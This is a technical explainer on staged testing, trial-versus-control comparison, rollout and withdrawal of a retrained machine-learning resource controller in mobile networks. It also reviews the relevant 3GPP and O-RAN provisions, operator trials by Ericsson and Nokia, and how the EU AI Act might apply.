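Suppose engineers have retrained the slicing policy used in the earlier examples, and the operator wants to replace version 1 with version 2 in 20,000 cells. The table covers version 2 from its first test to its withdrawal.

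| Stage | What version 2 does | What the stage can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Runs on recorded KPIs | Strange actions on known traffic | The effect of actions missing from the logs |
| Emulator | Controls an artificial network | Unstable control, conflicts with other controllers | Anything the emulator leaves out |
| Shadow running | Receives live KPIs while version 1 acts | Missing inputs, late outputs | The effect of its own actions |
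| Trial cells | Controls a few live cells | Common failures | Rare failures, and those that need many cells |
| Wider release | Controls batches of cells | Rarer failures, strain on shared equipment | Failures under conditions that have not yet occurred |
| Withdrawal | Stops acting | Whether service recovers without it | Why it failed |

### Before the model acts

3GPP, the partnership that writes technical specifications for mobile networks, covers model management in TS 28.105. The October 2025 edition, ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), distinguishes validation from testing. Validation data normally come from the same set as the training data and show the same patterns, whereas testing uses different data. If version 2 has overfitted to one summer's traffic, validation on other days from that summer may miss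 the problem, but a test on October's traffic could reveal it.

In an emulator, the network responds to the policy's actions. Bonati and colleagues ran two xApps on an emulated network with 7 base stations and 42 users, then showed how to move such programs to an indoor radio testbed and to larger testbeds in Salt Lake City and New York. Their emulator, Colosseum, recreates radio paths with digital filters whose settings come from equations or ray-tracing software, so it contains only conditions engineers have modelled. An operator can emulate a planned cell, as RANPilot does, but AT&T's laboratory tests did not reveal the error behind its 2024 outage.

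In shadow running, version 2 receives live measurements and computes a split, but the network does not apply that split. A short queue under version 1's 11 blocks therefore does not show whether the 8 blocks version 2 proposes would have been enough. Version 2 also never encounters the long queues its own decisions might cause.

Shadow running is a better test of a forecaster, because engineers can compare both versions' predictions with the same traffic. The comparison is still unreliable when the slice is full, since the logs then omit some of the demand.

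### Comparing trial cells with control cells

Version 2 first affects users in the trial cells. The operator estimates its effect by comparing the trial cells with similar control cells that keep version 1. These figures for dropped calls are illustrative.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial cells | 0.50% | 0.62% | +0.12 points |
| Control cells | 0.50% | 0.58% | +0.08 points |

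The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(0.62 − 0.50) − (0.58 − 0.50) = 0.04 percentage points

Without the control cells, the operator would have blamed version 2 for the whole 0.12-point rise. A storm or a faulty phone update could have caused the 0.08 points of it that both groups shared. The calculation assumes that dropped calls would have risen equally in both groups without version 2.

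Matching makes this assumption more plausible. The operator can pair cells with similar traffic, equipment and surroundings, then choose at random which cell in each pair gets version 2. If it instead chose the cells with the highest dropped-call rates last week, those rates would probably fall even without a new model, because a bad week is usually partly due to chance.

Control cells should also be far enough away that version 2 does not affect them. Suppose version 2 pushes some phones into neighbouring control cells, causing half of the 0.08-point rise in dropped calls there. Without version 2, dropped calls would have risen by only 0.04 points, so its real effect on the trial cells is 0.08 points, twice the estimate.

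The estimate is also uncertain because dropped calls are rare. If each group carries 200,000 calls in each period, the standard error is about 0.033 points, even if calls fail independently. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.10 points, so version 2 might have done no harm or more than twice the estimated harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 0.04 points, the operator would need about 1.1 million calls per group in each period, and probably more, because calls in the same cell often fail for the same reason.

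The operator also needs to check the change in each cell, because a 4-point rise in just one of 100 equally busy trial cells would produce the same 0.04-point average.

AT&T engineers published a method for assessing network changes long before operators deployed learned resource managers. *Robust Assessment of Changes in Cellular Networks* (Mahimkar, Ge and colleagues, 2013) describes Litmus, a tool that compares changed equipment with a control group because outside factors such as weather can also affect service. Litmus learns how the two groups' KPIs moved together before the change, then checks whether that relation holds afterwards.

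### Why rare failures need more cells or time

Suppose version 2 has a fault that affects a cell on average once every 10,000 days. A two-week trial in 20 cells covers 280 cell-days and has less than a 3% chance of revealing it. After release to all 20,000 cells, the fault would occur about twice a day.

The operator needs about 30,000 cell-days for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, which means running 1,000 cells for a month or 20 cells for more than four years. A trial with no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even after 280 trouble-free cell-days, a fault that occurs once every 93 cell-days remains statistically plausible.

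Running a trial in more cells reveals different faults from running it for longer. A trial in 1,000 cells in October would include many antenna types and kinds of street, but it cannot show how version 2 handles New Year's Eve. A year-long trial in 20 suburban cells would include New Year's Eve but no stadium. The trial cells should therefore include unusual sites, even though these are harder to match with control cells.

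### Wider release and withdrawal

The operator could then expand the release from 20 cells to 200, 2,000 and 20,000, pausing after each step. Some failures appear only at this stage because they depend on shared equipment. In the earlier server example, only 31 of the 100 slices could return to the baseline controller at once. An operator that released version 2 to 30 slices first could therefore return all 30 if that version failed.

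Before the trial starts, the operator should decide what will trigger a withdrawal. For instance, it could withdraw the model if a trial cell's dropped-call rate rises 1 percentage point more than its control's. Staff who set the limit after seeing the results may be tempted to excuse bad ones. Checking the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm, as it does with drift detectors.

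An operator who withdraws version 2 can replace it with version 1 or the baseline controller. Version 1 is a sensible choice if version 2 introduced the fault. If the network has changed, version 1 may perform even worse because its training data are older, so the baseline is the better choice.

Under 3GPP's definition, a retrained model accepts and produces the same types of data as the previous version, which makes it easier to return to that version. But a software update may have changed what a measurement means without changing its type, so the operator should check the previous version against current inputs before relying on it.

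Withdrawal can also help identify the cause of a fault. If the fault is not urgent, the operator can remove version 2 from half of the trial cells, chosen at random. If service improves only in those cells, version 2 was probably responsible.

### What 3GPP requires and recommends

According to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025), 3GPP made model management a network-wide function in Release 17, which introduced the specification TS 28.105. In Release 18, it studied learned models for the radio link between phones and base stations. The resulting report, TR 38.843, *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (2023), discusses monitoring models, switching between them, deactivating them and falling back to conventional methods.

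TR 38.843 imposes no requirements because it is a technical report, and 3GPP uses the word "shall" only in specifications. In TS 28.105, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The table summarises how the October 2025 edition of TS 28.105 treats the functions an operator needs for a staged release.

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Request that the system load a model, then follow and control the loading | Required |
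| Set a policy for models that the system loads by itself | Required |
| Obtain a model's outputs, its performance results and the actions they triggered | Required |
| Activate or deactivate the function that runs a model | Recommended |
| Identify models that may be harming KPIs | Recommended |
| Request a specific new version, or suspend or cancel an update | Recommended |
| Keep a record of model versions for later loading | Recommended |
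| Obtain a history of outputs and the conditions at the time | Recommended |
| Test a model in an emulator before deployment | Optional |

The requirements are therefore stronger for loading and observing a model than for switching it off. TS 28.105 describes two responses to a model that harms the network, ideally carried out without interrupting service. The operator can go back to running the network without a model, which depends on the recommended deactivation function, or restore an earlier model that performed better, which can use the required loading functions.

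These provisions cover what the management software can do, but operators do not have to use it, and they set their own performance thresholds. TS 28.105 also lets operators limit the range of values a model may output, which could act as a simple shield.

The five steps in the specification's model life cycle are training, testing, emulation, deployment and inference. Shadow running and trial cells are not separate steps, but an operator could build both, because the available functions let it obtain a model's output without acting on it and activate each loaded copy individually.

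Another Release 19 specification, 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, covers learned methods for directing radio beams, predicting radio conditions and locating phones. Under this specification, if the model runs in the network, the base station monitors its performance and does not tell phones about its decisions. If the model runs in a phone, the base station starts the monitoring and decides what to do with the results. The phone also reports which of its learned functions it can currently use, and any later changes.

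TS 28.105 lists energy saving, load balancing and mobility optimization as examples for the RAN. Neither specification's list includes link adaptation, although operators have already deployed learned models for it. The general functions in TS 28.105 could still apply if the vendor connects its model to them.

### O-RAN's offline-training rule

According to *AI/ ML workflow and use case in O-RAN*, an undated set of notes on the O-RAN Alliance's specifications, the Alliance requires offline training, even for reinforcement learning, and testing before a model is deployed. The offline training rule prevents an untrained policy from starting on live users, but it does not appear to forbid exploration after release.

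Bonati and colleagues describe a typical workflow in which engineers collect data, design and test a model, deploy it, and then fine-tune it with data from the running network. If fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, it produces a new version, and earlier test results may no longer apply.

The notes also call for modular applications that can share data without information about one another's data needs. This design should make an xApp easier to replace, but a new version can still disrupt another controller in the same cell.

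### Commercial use by December 2026

Ericsson's model for link adaptation has the clearest public path from testing to commercial use. RCR Wireless' *Ericsson, Bell Canada boost performance with AI-native link adaptation* (April 2025) reported a field test at Ericsson's research site in Ottawa. A trial with Optus in Australia followed, which Ericsson (2026) announced in March 2026. The larger T-Mobile trials in the United States and BT's deployment in London came next.

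| Announced | Operator | Stage | Download throughput | Data per unit of spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Bell Canada | Field test | Up to 20% higher | Up to 10% higher |
| March 2026 | Optus | Field trial | Over 20% higher per cell in medium to poor radio conditions | Not given here |
| May 2026 | T-Mobile US | Large-scale live trials | Up to 15% higher | Nearly 10% higher |
| November 2026 | BT (EE) | Commercial deployment in London | 26% higher on average | Over 13% higher |

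The companies reported all of these gains themselves. According to Ericsson, T-Mobile's large-scale results matched earlier tests in smaller areas. This suggests the gains did not depend on a few favourable sites, but the announcement gives no breakdown by cell.

Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson* reported a target of commercial release in the third quarter of 2026, but this does not confirm that T-Mobile met it.

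BT announced its deployment on 26 November, less than three months after the trial, which covered only North London. Voice&Data reports that BT installed the software remotely on existing equipment and reported no increase in energy use. According to TelecomTalk's *How a Software Update Made EE’s London 5G Downloads 26% Faster* (2026), BT did not publish speeds before and after the update or results by neighbourhood. Neither account states whether BT used control cells.

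BT's two gains can both be correct, although one is twice the other. In a simple model where active users share a cell equally, average download speed is roughly the cell's capacity minus its average traffic. If a cell can carry 100 Mbit/s and its traffic averages 50 Mbit/s, the speed is 50 Mbit/s. If capacity rises by 13% and traffic stays the same, the speed rises to 63 Mbit/s, a gain of 26%. The example's close match to BT's figures may be a coincidence, because BT has not published its cells' load.

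The companies' figures are hard to compare because the gain in speed depends on how much traffic a cell carries. In the model, the same 13% gain in capacity would raise speeds by 16% in a cell with 20 Mbit/s of traffic and by 65% in a cell with 80 Mbit/s. A change in traffic during a trial could therefore alter the reported throughput gain even if the software performed as before.

Nokia is at an earlier stage with its own AI-based radio software, which runs on Nvidia hardware. Nokia (2026) lists learned methods for estimating radio conditions, directing beams, grouping users and scheduling. In laboratory measurements with Deutsche Telekom, learned estimation typically raised upload throughput by 10% to 15%, and the companies plan field tests. Elisa, a Finnish operator, has run phone calls, mobile data and video analysis on the platform in its Helsinki 5G network.

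BT plans a live trial of Nokia's platform in Birmingham in 2027, and Orange plans laboratory and live tests. Observer's *Nokia CEO Justin Hotard Takes His Nvidia-Backed Network Pitch to VodafoneThree* (2026) reports that a trial on SoftBank's commercial network in Japan is also planned for 2027, and that VodafoneThree will test the platform in a British laboratory, then at selected sites, and compare its capacity, reliability and spectrum use with those of its existing network.

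In October 2026, Nokia announced a call over T-Mobile's live network from a commercial cell site. The call shows that the system can connect a user through real equipment, but it reveals almost nothing about rare failures. About 20 operators are working with Nokia and Nvidia, but Observer notes that this interest has yet to lead to an order for Nokia.

None of these accounts gives results for the worst cells, the number of times a model fell back to fixed rules, or a retraining schedule. Optus's result for medium to poor radio conditions comes closest to showing how weaker connections fared, but it is a gain across a group of cells or users, some of which may have had worse service.

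### Who can see and change the model

The vendor usually knows the most about a model inside its base-station software. 3GPP does not standardize the models or their algorithms, and it specifies that base stations do not exchange model-specific performance data over the RAN's standard interfaces. An operator that wants this data has to get it through the management system.

TS 28.105 lets the operator request retraining, suggest training data and set performance requirements, but gives it limited knowledge of what happens inside the model. The training software may use all, some or none of the suggested data. An operator that asks for a better model may not learn what the supplier's software did to produce one.

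Who supplies the model also matters. BT could activate Ericsson's link-adaptation feature remotely, but the public accounts do not show whether BT can inspect or retrain the model. TelecomTV reports that Ericsson sells its package as a software subscription, which includes tools for continuous learning and a feature called Augmented Observability for AI in RAN. The article does not explain what operators can observe or whether the learning tools change models on live networks.

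Operators can have more control over rApps. Verizon has already used one it developed to automate handovers for home and business internet customers. It planned to deploy Ericsson's controller nationwide in 2026 and add rApps from both companies, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026). Verizon can inspect and change its own rApps, but may need Ericsson's help with the others. If rApps from the two companies conflict, engineers from both may have to work out which one to withdraw.

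### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

Annex III of the EU's AI Act (2024) classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure". Public mobile networks can count as critical digital infrastructure, because the Act relies on a list in another EU law that includes providers of public communications networks. It is less clear whether a learned resource manager is a safety component.

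Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples include fire-alarm controls in cloud-computing centres. A model that raises download speeds fits this description poorly. But the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers health or safety, and a faulty slice manager could block emergency calls. Most resource managers therefore seem to fall outside the category, though one that protects capacity for emergency services is more likely to qualify.

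The main duties for systems in this category apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, has different duties from the deployer, which uses it. If a vendor's software contains a high-risk model, the vendor would normally be the provider and the operator the deployer. An operator that built its own high-risk rApp could be both.
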